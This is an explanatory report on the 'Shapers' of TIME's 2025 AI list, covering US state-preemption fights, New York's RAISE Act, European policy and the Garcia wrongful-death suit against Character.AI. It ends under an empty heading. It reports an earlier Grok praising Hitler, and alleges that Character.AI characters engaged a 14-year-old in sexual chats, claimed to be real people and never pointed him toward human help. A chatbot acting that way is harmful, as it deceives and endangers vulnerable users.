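# The Shapers on TIME's 2025 AI list: who they are and where they stand on regulation and harm

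## Who TIME named and how the list was made

The TIME100 AI is an annual list of the 100 people whom the American magazine TIME considers most influential in artificial intelligence. The magazine launched it in 2023, soon after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought the technology to wide public attention. The third edition went online on 28 August 2025 and ran in the print issue dated 8 September. TIME chooses people for their influence, whether good or bad. In Elon Musk's entry in that print issue, TIME (2025) reported that an earlier version of his chatbot, Grok, had praised Adolf Hitler.

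The list has four sections: Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. Most of the Leaders ran companies, most of the Innovators built products or made art with AI, and many of the Thinkers were researchers. The Shapers were the most mixed group and the largest. TIME's web page *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) has 27 entries for Shapers, 24 for Innovators and 23 for Leaders.

TIME's editors and reporters spent months researching candidates and asked industry leaders and dozens of expert sources for recommendations, according to its press release (TIME, 2025). Ayesha Javed, a TIME editor, oversaw the selection. The release gave no criteria, scores or votes, and no definition of a Shaper, so the sections are only loosely distinguished. For example, TIME listed OpenAI's chief executive among the Leaders, its head of global policy among the Shapers and its head of model behavior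 among the Thinkers. Only 16 of the people on the list had been on it before.

The State of AI (2026), a small commentary site, pointed out about the following year's edition that a list made by asking prominent people for names partly measures whom the field would like to see recognized. Such a list also lags, since people tend to become visible well after they have done the work.

### The 27 Shapers

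TIME did not subdivide the Shapers. The groups in this table follow each person's main public role in August 2025.

| Group | Shaper | Role as TIME printed it |
|---|---|---|
| Government (14) | David Sacks | AI and Crypto Czar, U.S. |
| | Marsha Blackburn | U.S. Senator, Tennessee |
| | Chris Murphy | U.S. Senator, Connecticut |
| | Alex Bores | Member, New York State assembly |
| | Jeffrey Kessler | U.S. trade official |
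| | Doug Matty | U.S. Defense Department official |
| | Henna Virkkunen | EVP, Tech, European Commission |
| | Peter Kyle | Technology Secretary, U.K. |
| | Oliver Ilott | Director, U.K. AI Security Institute |
| | Clara Chappaz | AI Minister, France |
| | Abhishek Singh | CEO, IndiaAI Mission |
| | Bosun Tijani | Minister, Nigeria |
| | Paula Ingabire | ICT and Innovation Minister, Rwanda |
| | Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan | Chair, G42 |
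| Campaigners, unions and academics (9) | Stuart Russell | Co-founder, IASEAI |
| | Fei-Fei Li | Professor, Stanford University |
| | Milagros Miceli | Founder, Data Workers' Inquiry |
| | Ed Newton-Rex | Founder and CEO, Fairly Trained |
| | Elliston Berry | AI-harms activist |
| | Bruce Reed | Head of AI, Common Sense Media |
| | Randi Weingarten | President, American Federation of Teachers |
| | Duncan Crabtree-Ireland | Executive director, SAG-AFTRA |
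| | Megan Garcia | Chatbot-harms activist |
| Business (4) | Joshua Kushner | Founder, Thrive Capital |
| | Chase Lochmiller | Co-founder and CEO, Crusoe Energy |
| | Chris Lehane | Chief global affairs officer, OpenAI |
| | Peter Thiel | Partner, Founders Fund |

A few people could fit in a different group. The print magazine lists Sheikh Tahnoun as chair of the Emirati AI firm G42, but he is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It lists Li as a professor, while TIME's web page adds that she is chief executive of World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million by September 2024.

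By a rough count, eleven of the section's 27 profiles are about building AI, spreading it or removing rules that hinder it, and ten are about limiting it or protecting people from it. The other six (Li, Virkkunen, Chappaz, Ilott, Kessler and Weingarten) are hard to place in either group.

TIME labels only two of the 27 Shapers as harms activists, Berry and Garcia. Berry's classmates used an AI app to fabricate nude images of her, and she then campaigned for a federal law against such material. Garcia's profile is the only one based on a lawsuit over harm. She sued after her 14-year-old son became obsessed with a companion chatbot from the company Character.AI and died by suicide. Companion chatbots are designed for continuing personal or emotional conversation, often in the role of a character. Part of her case depends on product liability, the legal responsibility of a maker or seller for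 harm caused by a defective product or a missing warning.

TIME named other Shapers for wanting AI to move faster. Sacks, the White House adviser, had urged the US to move quickly to beat China, and the plan he and other advisers presented in July 2025 would loosen restrictions on AI. Kyle had set up a British office to make it easier to bring new technologies to market. TIME's description of Lehane is almost hostile. The magazine wrote that OpenAI had dropped any pretense of welcoming regulation, and that Lehane's job was to manage the company's response to the politics of the Trump administration.

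The list also includes legislators who wanted rules. Murphy had accused the leading AI companies of a "fraud" on the public, and Bores had drafted a safety bill for New York. Blackburn's entry concerns the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. She withdrew her support for it. The moratorium was an attempt at federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject.

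### Money, chips and national plans

Nine of the Shapers have little to do with either campaigning or lawmaking. TIME picked them for what they finance, build, buy or administer.

Kushner's firm Thrive Capital was an early backer of OpenAI and has also invested in the data company Databricks and in Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A newer arm, Thrive Holdings, buys ordinary businesses and tries to improve them with AI over the long term. Lochmiller's Crusoe Energy was building the first phase of Stargate, a US data-center project that could cost up to $500 billion. That phase is in Abilene, Texas, and Crusoe planned to power it mostly with wind. TIME argues that Thiel's techno-libertarian views reach the top of US policymaking because several of the people making AI policy, including Sacks and Vice President J.D. Vance, are his collaborators or protégés. The profile doesn't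 identify any decision that changed because of these relationships.

TIME credits Sheikh Tahnoun with shaping a plan for the UAE to invest $1.4 trillion in American AI infrastructure over a decade, as well as a new data-center campus in Abu Dhabi, which he announced with President Trump.

Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, works on export rules for AI chips and on catching smugglers, to keep the most important technologies from US adversaries. Matty was the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and his office was behind the contracts the department announced in July 2025 for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

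The three remaining officials run national AI programs in countries that do not host the leading laboratories. Singh heads the IndiaAI Mission, a government project that supplies data, supports startups and widens access to AI. By August 2025 it had supported 30 applications in farming, health, climate and governance. India's IT ministry held the fourth global AI summit under the same mission, in New Delhi in February 2026. Tijani, a former entrepreneur, launched Nigeria's AI strategy in April 2025 and leads a program to train three million Nigerians in technical skills by 2027. The program had trained nearly 300,000 people, about a tenth of its target, when TIME went to press. Ingabire's ministry secured a $7.5 million partnership with the Gates Foundation for a Rwandan center that will look for uses of AI in agriculture, health and education.

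The Emirati plan is nearly 200,000 times the size of the Rwandan one, yet TIME put both in the same section. The State of AI makes a similar complaint about the 2026 list, which put a man whose decisions limit what chips China can make alongside Paris Hilton, whose remarks on AI reach an enormous audience. Both can be called influential, but the word gives little idea of how much either of them changes.

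### What a profile is evidence of

Russell, who co-founded the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, got a two-page feature with an interview. Most of the others got a paragraph in print, and Lehane, Ingabire and Sheikh Tahnoun got one sentence each. Entries this short are good evidence of what TIME's editors thought mattered in August 2025, but weak evidence of the effect each person had.

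TIME writes that Blackburn's move "clears the way" for states to keep regulating. That depends on how the Senate would have voted without her move, which a hundred words in a magazine cannot establish. TIME also presents the federal Take It Down Act as the result of Berry and her mother's work with Senator Ted Cruz. It may well be, but a law has many sponsors, and a profile of one person can leave the others out.

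Several other entries are based on measures that had not yet taken effect. Bores's bill was waiting for the governor's signature, and Kyle's plan consisted of 50 recommendations. Tijani's figures come closest to a measured result, but they give the number of people trained rather than what the training did for them.

The framing also shifts within a single issue. In the opening letter, editor-in-chief Sam Jacobs names Chappaz, the French minister, among the voices "warning" about AI, along with Pope Leo XIV and the researcher Yoshua Bengio. Her profile, some fifty pages later, contains no warnings and describes her defending French independence in AI, setting up an institute to test systems, and unveiling an ambitious plan to work AI into the French economy.

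### Owner, partners and sponsors

TIME disclosed business ties to some of the companies on its list in footnotes to the 2025 issue. Its owner and co-chair, Marc Benioff, is also chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The footnotes mark TIME's technology partners, companies Salesforce has invested in, companies Benioff has personally invested in, and Salesforce itself, whose executive Adam Evans was among the Leaders.

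Two Shapers carry such footnote marks. Li has those for both Benioff and Salesforce. They appear beside Stanford University's name but presumably refer to World Labs, which the profile describes later. Lehane has one because OpenAI is a technology partner of TIME. In the editor's letter, Jacobs credits partnerships with AI companies such as OpenAI with making TIME one of the most cited sources on ChatGPT. He also mentions audio briefings made with Scale AI, whose co-founder Alexandr Wang was on the list as a Leader. The footnotes cover only TIME's own ties, though the honorees also have many ties to one another. Four of the 27 Shapers' profiles name OpenAI: as Lehane's employer, as Kushner's investment, as a contractor to Matty's department, and as a funder of the teacher-training program that Weingarten's union runs.

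TIME planned a dinner in San Francisco on 13 October 2025 for people on the list and others in the field. The press release names PepsiCo as the dinner's premier partner and Cognizant, General Catalyst and Qualcomm as signature partners. The chief executives of two sponsors, Ravi Kumar S of Cognizant and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm, were on the 2025 list as Leaders.

None of this shows that sponsorship influenced the choice. Large technology companies are likely both to sponsor an AI dinner and to have chief executives whom an editor would consider. Cognizant sponsored again in 2026, but Kumar was in neither the Leaders nor the Innovators section, which is slight evidence against a simple exchange of sponsorship for a place on the list. The State of AI, which lists Deloitte and Booking.com as the other 2026 sponsors, reports no sign that sponsors affect who gets named. It raises the narrower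 concern that TIME has built a business on bringing the AI industry together at events, with the list supplying the guests.

### The 2026 list

TIME published the fourth edition on 27 August 2026, with the same four sections. The Express Tribune's *TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Jacobs calling the AI landscape increasingly "explosive and divisive".

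Fei-Fei Li is the only one of the 27 Shapers of 2025 confirmed to have returned to the 2026 list. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), reported that she was on the new list and its cover, as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs. Princeton University's *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) shows that she was on the first list too. None of the 27 is among the new Leaders or Innovators, so Li's 2026 entry must fall under Shapers or Thinkers.

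The new Shapers come from a similar range of jobs. *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (TIME, 2026) opens its Shapers section with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the UN's telecommunications agency; the actor and campaigner Joseph Gordon-Levitt; and Pat Grady and Alfred Lin of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ* (Вильтовский, 2026) also names Paris Hilton, Senator Bernie Sanders and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. None of these seven was a Shaper in 2025.

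Sanders told TIME that the development of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, has to stop. The State of AI takes entries like his as a sign that the list's critics now have institutions behind them, which it calls new. That may be new compared with 2023, but the 2025 Shapers already included two union leaders and a senator who had called talk of ethical AI "whitewash".

Dropping off the list is weak evidence that a person has lost standing, because TIME designs the list to turn over. *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) presents the fourth edition as "the best new additions" to a community of AI leaders. The clearest example is Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who is not a Shaper. TIME left him out in 2026, although he had been on all three earlier editions and Nvidia had just reported some of the largest quarterly earnings in American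 corporate history. *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) objected to his omission.

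## What the policymakers did in office

For the Americans among the Shapers, the record of government since 2025 is mostly a dispute over whether states may regulate AI while Congress has not. Congress had dealt with AI only piecemeal, for example through the Take It Down Act on non-consensual intimate imagery, and state legislatures had moved ahead of it. The question is still open. On 2 December 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that no new laws had followed after the heads of the AI companies asked for federal rules that autumn.

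### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's "big, beautiful" tax and spending bill. A short clause in it would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, the clause would have blocked enforcement of existing state laws as well as new ones, in fields such as hiring, housing and government benefits.

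Senators led by Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, then rewrote the clause to comply with Senate rules, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. They replaced the flat ban with a requirement that any state wanting a share of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure stop enforcing its AI laws. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, states with AI laws and healthy budgets would decline the money, and the text did not make clear whether a state that accepted it could also lose its existing broadband grants.

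Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican, had reason to worry about the clause's effect on children's safety online and on Nashville's music industry. Tennessee had protected that industry in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, a law against using an artist's voice or likeness in AI-generated songs without consent. She first tried to bargain with Cruz. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) describes their talks to cut the moratorium from ten years to five, and the compromise also had exceptions for children and artists. The two had reportedly agreed on 30 June, but by the end of that day she was a lead sponsor of an amendment to delete the whole provision, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the moratorium.

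Accounts differ somewhat on why Blackburn changed her mind. In TIME's *Marsha Blackburn*, Chow (2025) attributes it to loud criticism, above all from child-safety campaigners. Cruz blamed "outside interests". In WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*, he insists that the deal protected children and artists, that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Blackburn cited "problems with the language". Chow and Cruz both describe her as yielding to outside pressure, but they disagree about whether that pressure was right.

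At about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the clause. Trump signed the bill without it three days later. The margin is poor evidence of what senators think about federal preemption, since Cruz himself voted to strike and there was little to gain by defending the clause after the deal behind it had collapsed. The vote was still a defeat for the clause's powerful backers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) lists David Sacks, his White House colleague Michael Kratsios, Microsoft and Meta among them.

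Chow goes further and credits Blackburn's defiance, "in no small part", for the state laws on advanced AI that followed. That claim would be fair for the House text but is weaker for the Senate's version, because California and New York could perhaps have refused the money and legislated anyway. The uncertainty over broadband grants is the main reason to think they might have hesitated.

### Blackburn's own rulebook

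Blackburn had never objected to preemption itself, but she wanted federal legislation to come first. In her statement on the day of the vote, she said states had to keep their powers "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on matters such as children's safety and privacy (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill*, 2025).

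Senator Marsha Blackburn published an outline of what she named the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in December 2025 and a discussion draft in March 2026. In July 2025 she had described the states as "standing in the gap", but in her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) she complained of a "patchwork of state laws" that had hindered innovation.

The draft is far from the light regulation that the moratorium's supporters wanted. As summarized in Senator Marsha Blackburn's office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it would:

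- place a duty of care on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users
- let federal and state attorneys general, and private parties, sue over defective design or a missing warning
- end Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post
- establish that training a model on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use
- set up a program in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced systems for dangers such as loss of control

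Blackburn promises "one federal rulebook", but her office's summaries don't identify which state laws the draft would override. State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcing the federal rules. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is an obvious test, since the draft would create a federal right that largely overlaps with it.

Blackburn may soon deal with the issue as a governor instead of a senator. Tennessee voters elected her governor in November 2026, and she must resign from the Senate to take office (Associated Press, *Republican Marsha Blackburn wins election for governor in Tennessee*, 2026). She won by 2.5 points, the closest margin in a Tennessee governor's race in 130 years (Davis, *Tennessee elects first female governor*, 2026). Her departure will leave her AI bill, which never got beyond a discussion draft, without its author in the Senate.

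### New York's RAISE Act

The New York law TIME had in mind was the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, wrote as a member of the State Assembly. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Both chambers passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to make it much more like SB 53, which California had adopted in September.

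| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as signed and amended | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What they must publish | A safety and security protocol, with redactions | A framework for managing catastrophic risk | A framework for managing catastrophic risk |
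| When they must report incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Start date | None: the amended version replaced it | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |

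The final law cut the fines by 90%, but the loss of the ban on release matters more. The June text barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A court might have had to decide whether a particular model was too dangerous to release. The final law leaves that judgment to the company, which must write down how it manages such risks, publish that document and tell the state when something goes wrong.

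The signed version is stronger in one respect, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers and read what they file.

### The campaign against Bores

Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in the Manhattan district of retiring Democrat Jerry Nadler. Leading the Future, a political fund that favors light regulation, made him its top target. Its donors include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and it spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

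He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, the Washington Examiner reported in *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner is almost certain to go to Congress.

More AI money was spent for Bores than against him. Public First Action, a group with links to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to the West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. Lasher, who won, had also backed regulation by co-sponsoring the RAISE Act. Bores's defeat is therefore hard to read as AI money punishing a regulator. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) also rejects that reading, and says the result is unlikely to make other candidates avoid AI safety.

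The wider election record also makes it hard to attribute the four-point loss to advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that the two AI camps spent more than $50 million across 35 elections, with the safety side spending slightly more, and found that the companies had received very little in return. The loss could have had many causes, since the field was crowded and included a member of the Kennedy family.

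Bores's term in the Assembly ends on 31 December 2026, the day before his law takes effect.

### Li and the California law

In 2024 Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, arguing that it would hurt academic research and openly shared models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and asked Li to help lead a group that would advise on what to do instead. Her co-leads were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court.

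The group's final report, published in June 2025, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outside experts be able to check those disclosures, that the law protect employees who report dangers, and that the state collect incident reports. The report summed up this approach as "trust but verify".

SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It doesn't require an independent audit, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, which is a much weaker check than having to use them.

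So the report shaped a law that New York then largely copied. Li's share of the credit is less clear, because she was one of the group's three leaders, and State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had been trying to regulate frontier developers since before the group existed.

### The case for a single federal rule

Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, has made the fullest case against state regulation. He argues that the United States may lose a race with China that he considers vital if American companies must satisfy up to fifty legislatures and their Chinese rivals need not. He also argued in December 2025 that AI is plainly interstate commerce, which the US Constitution leaves to Congress, because a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and sell it in all of them.

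That month Trump signed an executive order along these lines. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to use some federal broadband money as leverage. It also made Sacks and Kratsios jointly responsible for drafting a federal law to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The order is the firmest evidence of Sacks's influence in office, because it assigns him a task by name. But an executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state's law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

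Chris Lehane has argued for a national rule on OpenAI's behalf. In March 2025 he signed its proposals for the administration's AI plan, in which the company asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI has since become more accommodating, expressing support for New York's amended law while still asking for a federal one. Lehane is a lobbyist, so his record consists of requests, and it is difficult to separate his effect from that of OpenAI, which Washington would listen to anyway.

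Sacks left the czar's post in March 2026, when his time as a special government employee ended, Reuters reported. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which makes recommendations but cannot issue rules. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that nearly all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of large technology companies.

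In September 2026 Sacks told CBS that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) gives his view of who should deal with the risk. On 30 November he criticized a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for mandatory risk assessments and government power to block dangerous models. Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. He objected in particular to a threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training computation, which is about a hundredth of what leading models use, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

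The objection has some force against a low threshold, but much less against the state laws that passed, because they exempt startups with under $500 million in revenue from most requirements. VandeHei and Allen also cite safety advocates who reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

### What the states and Congress answered

The states answer that somebody has to act in the meantime, and politicians from both parties agree. In a statement released by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, thanked her for defending the states' power to restrain companies that may be more powerful than any before them. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's former press secretary, called the end of the moratorium a "monumental win for Republican Governors". In the Senate Commerce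 Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said states can, for example, act against robocalls and deepfakes and make safety laws for self-driving cars.

New York's amendments also weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state laws in practice, because they leave two large states with nearly the same law on frontier models. Developers still have to track two reporting deadlines. The complaint is stronger for the many other state laws on hiring, housing and chatbots, which the moratorium would also have frozen.

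In 2026, a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan revived the push to preempt state AI laws. It would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought this was too little.

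The Senate talks went further. By September Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, was negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, over a requirement that developers design their models to guard against catastrophe. The proposal would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could appeal to a federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the proposal would override state AI laws and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. No bill text had been released, and by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

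Under the July 2025 proposal, states would have given up their powers in exchange for a share of a fund. A year later, negotiators from both parties were discussing preemption only as part of a bargain that put duties on developers. This is close to the condition Blackburn had set, but AI capabilities and public alarm also grew greatly during that year, and either could explain the change.

### Murphy and the jobs argument

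Chris Murphy, the Connecticut Democrat, focuses on jobs rather than catastrophe or states' rights. He thinks companies are racing to market with artificial general intelligence, systems that could do most of what people do, and that no single company can slow down for the sake of the workers it displaces without falling behind. In his view, only government can change the terms of that race. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, also quotes him predicting that it will be "good politics for whichever party" takes the threat to jobs more seriously.

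Murphy has said more about AI and jobs than he has proposed in legislation. In October 2025 he co-sponsored the GUARD Act, a bill to keep companion chatbots away from minors, which does not address employment. Blackburn's draft addresses jobs more directly by requiring certain companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. This would measure the job losses Murphy describes but would not slow them, and the draft has not become law. Murphy won re-election in 2024 and was not up for election in 2026.

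### Europe

European officials, by contrast, already had a comprehensive law in force. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has spent much of her term trying to lighten it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's AI Act and delaying its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit. The proposal would delay these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Virkkunen argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Digital-rights groups called the package a rollback. Separate duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

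In Britain, Peter Kyle's growth plan of January 2025 promised twenty times as much public computing power by 2030 and special zones where data centers could get faster planning approval. He had little time to carry it out before a reshuffle moved him to the business department on 5 September 2025, eight days after TIME published its list. Andy Burnham, who has since become prime minister, calls for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

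Oliver Ilott's AI Security Institute got £240 million in the government's June 2025 spending review. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but it depends on their developers for access and cannot stop a release.

In France, Clara Chappaz pursued national independence in AI and government testing of the technology. Her government created a testing institute in January 2025. It coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies and has no regulatory powers. Chappaz left the government in October 2025, when a new cabinet took office.

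## Megan Garcia's lawsuit and what the court decided

Megan Garcia sued an AI chatbot company under existing law while lawmakers were debating new rules for AI. Her case was the first wrongful-death suit against such a company, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the two organizations that represented her. The case settled in January 2026, before a jury heard it.

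### The death and the complaint

Garcia's eldest son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. Most public information about his last year comes from Garcia's complaint. The judge summarized the complaint in an order, which Garcia later included in her testimony to the Senate (Garcia, 2025, *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

The complaint alleges that Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became addicted within a couple of months. Users of the app chat with "Characters" that imitate fictional people, celebrities or professionals, and Sewell mostly chose ones from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were allegedly romantic or sexual. He became withdrawn, quit a school basketball team and did worse in class. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. Garcia says that when Sewell confided suicidal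 thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human who could help.

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Orlando. She also sued its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both men had built chatbot technology before leaving in 2021. Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal to license the startup's technology. In response to the lawsuit, Character.AI said it cared deeply about its users' safety and pointed to protections it had announced the day she sued, The Independent reported.

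The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which are requests to end a case early because the claims would fail legally even if the alleged facts were true. Judge Anne Conway ruled on them in May 2025.

| Claim | What Garcia would have had to prove | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Strict product liability | The app was a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused Sewell's death | Could proceed, for defects in design |
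| Failure to warn | The lack of a warning caused the death, and Garcia did not already know the risks | Could proceed |
| Negligence | The defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control, took too little care, and so caused the death | Could proceed |
| Negligence per se | They broke a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a child under 16, and this caused harm | Could proceed |
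| Deceptive trade practices | They deceived users, for instance with characters that insisted they were real people, and this caused actual damage | Could proceed |
| Unjust enrichment | They unfairly kept a benefit that came directly from Sewell, such as his subscription fees or data | Could proceed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct, aimed at Garcia or happening in her presence, caused her severe distress | Dismissed |

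The wrongful-death claim required Garcia to prove an underlying wrong, such as negligence. The court dismissed the emotional-distress claim because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact, and because the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell without his mother's knowledge. Garcia voluntarily dropped Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the suit.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

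The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because a chatbot's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. Conway held that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as a court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

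The companies had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, where the Constitution protects expression. Conway replied that they had not explained how they were similar. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. She then cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 Supreme Court case whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model. To Conway, Character.AI's output seemed closer to that situation.

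Tech Justice Law reads this as a conclusion that chatbot outputs lack the human intent that speech requires, but the order leaves that question open. Better arguments later in the case could have changed the answer.

The free-speech group FIRE thought the judge had already gone too far. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis "cursory" and argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression made with any other tool. It also cites the company's argument that the First Amendment has defeated similar suits against other media for decades. That history would have been a serious obstacle to claims about what the characters said, but it is less relevant to a claim that the app failed to check a child's age.

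### Why the app could count as a product

Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and have rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* and violent video games for that reason. Conway avoided the problem by separating the app from the conversations in it. A Florida court had drawn a similar distinction for Lyft's ride-hailing app, in a suit alleging that the app had distracted a driver who then hit someone.

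Garcia complained about both the app's content, such as remarks about suicide, and its design. On design, she alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no adequate way to report problems, did not let users exclude indecent material and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged defects, and she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from them.

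The characters' mannerisms are the hardest to classify. A company chooses to make its characters hesitate and say "Uhm", but a user encounters that choice as words in a conversation. Much of Garcia's case concerned how human the characters seemed, so a trial would probably have had to address how to classify these mannerisms.

The classification matters because strict liability doesn't require proof that a company was careless. In JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the law professor John McGinnis objects that courts cannot foresee the full effects of such a rule, which could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm. His objection is weaker against Garcia's negligence claim, which would have required her to show a lack of reasonable care.

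### Why Google stayed in the case

Garcia argued that Google was liable both for supplying a component of a defective product and for aiding and abetting the startup. On the first claim, she alleged that the model behind Character.AI "was invented and initially built at Google", and that the app could not have existed without the chips and cloud computing Google provided. The second claim required actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. To show this, Garcia pointed to Google employees' research into the dangers of LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that the founders had worked on and that Google had refused to release.

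Conway found both theories sufficient for the case to continue. The allegation about where the model came from was made partly "on information and belief", which lawyers use for claims a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. The $2.7 billion deal came about five months after Sewell's death and could not have contributed to it, so Garcia needed evidence about the earlier relationship. Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

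The founders also argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on this and let the founders raise the argument again after 90 days, which Shazeer did.

### What the ruling settled

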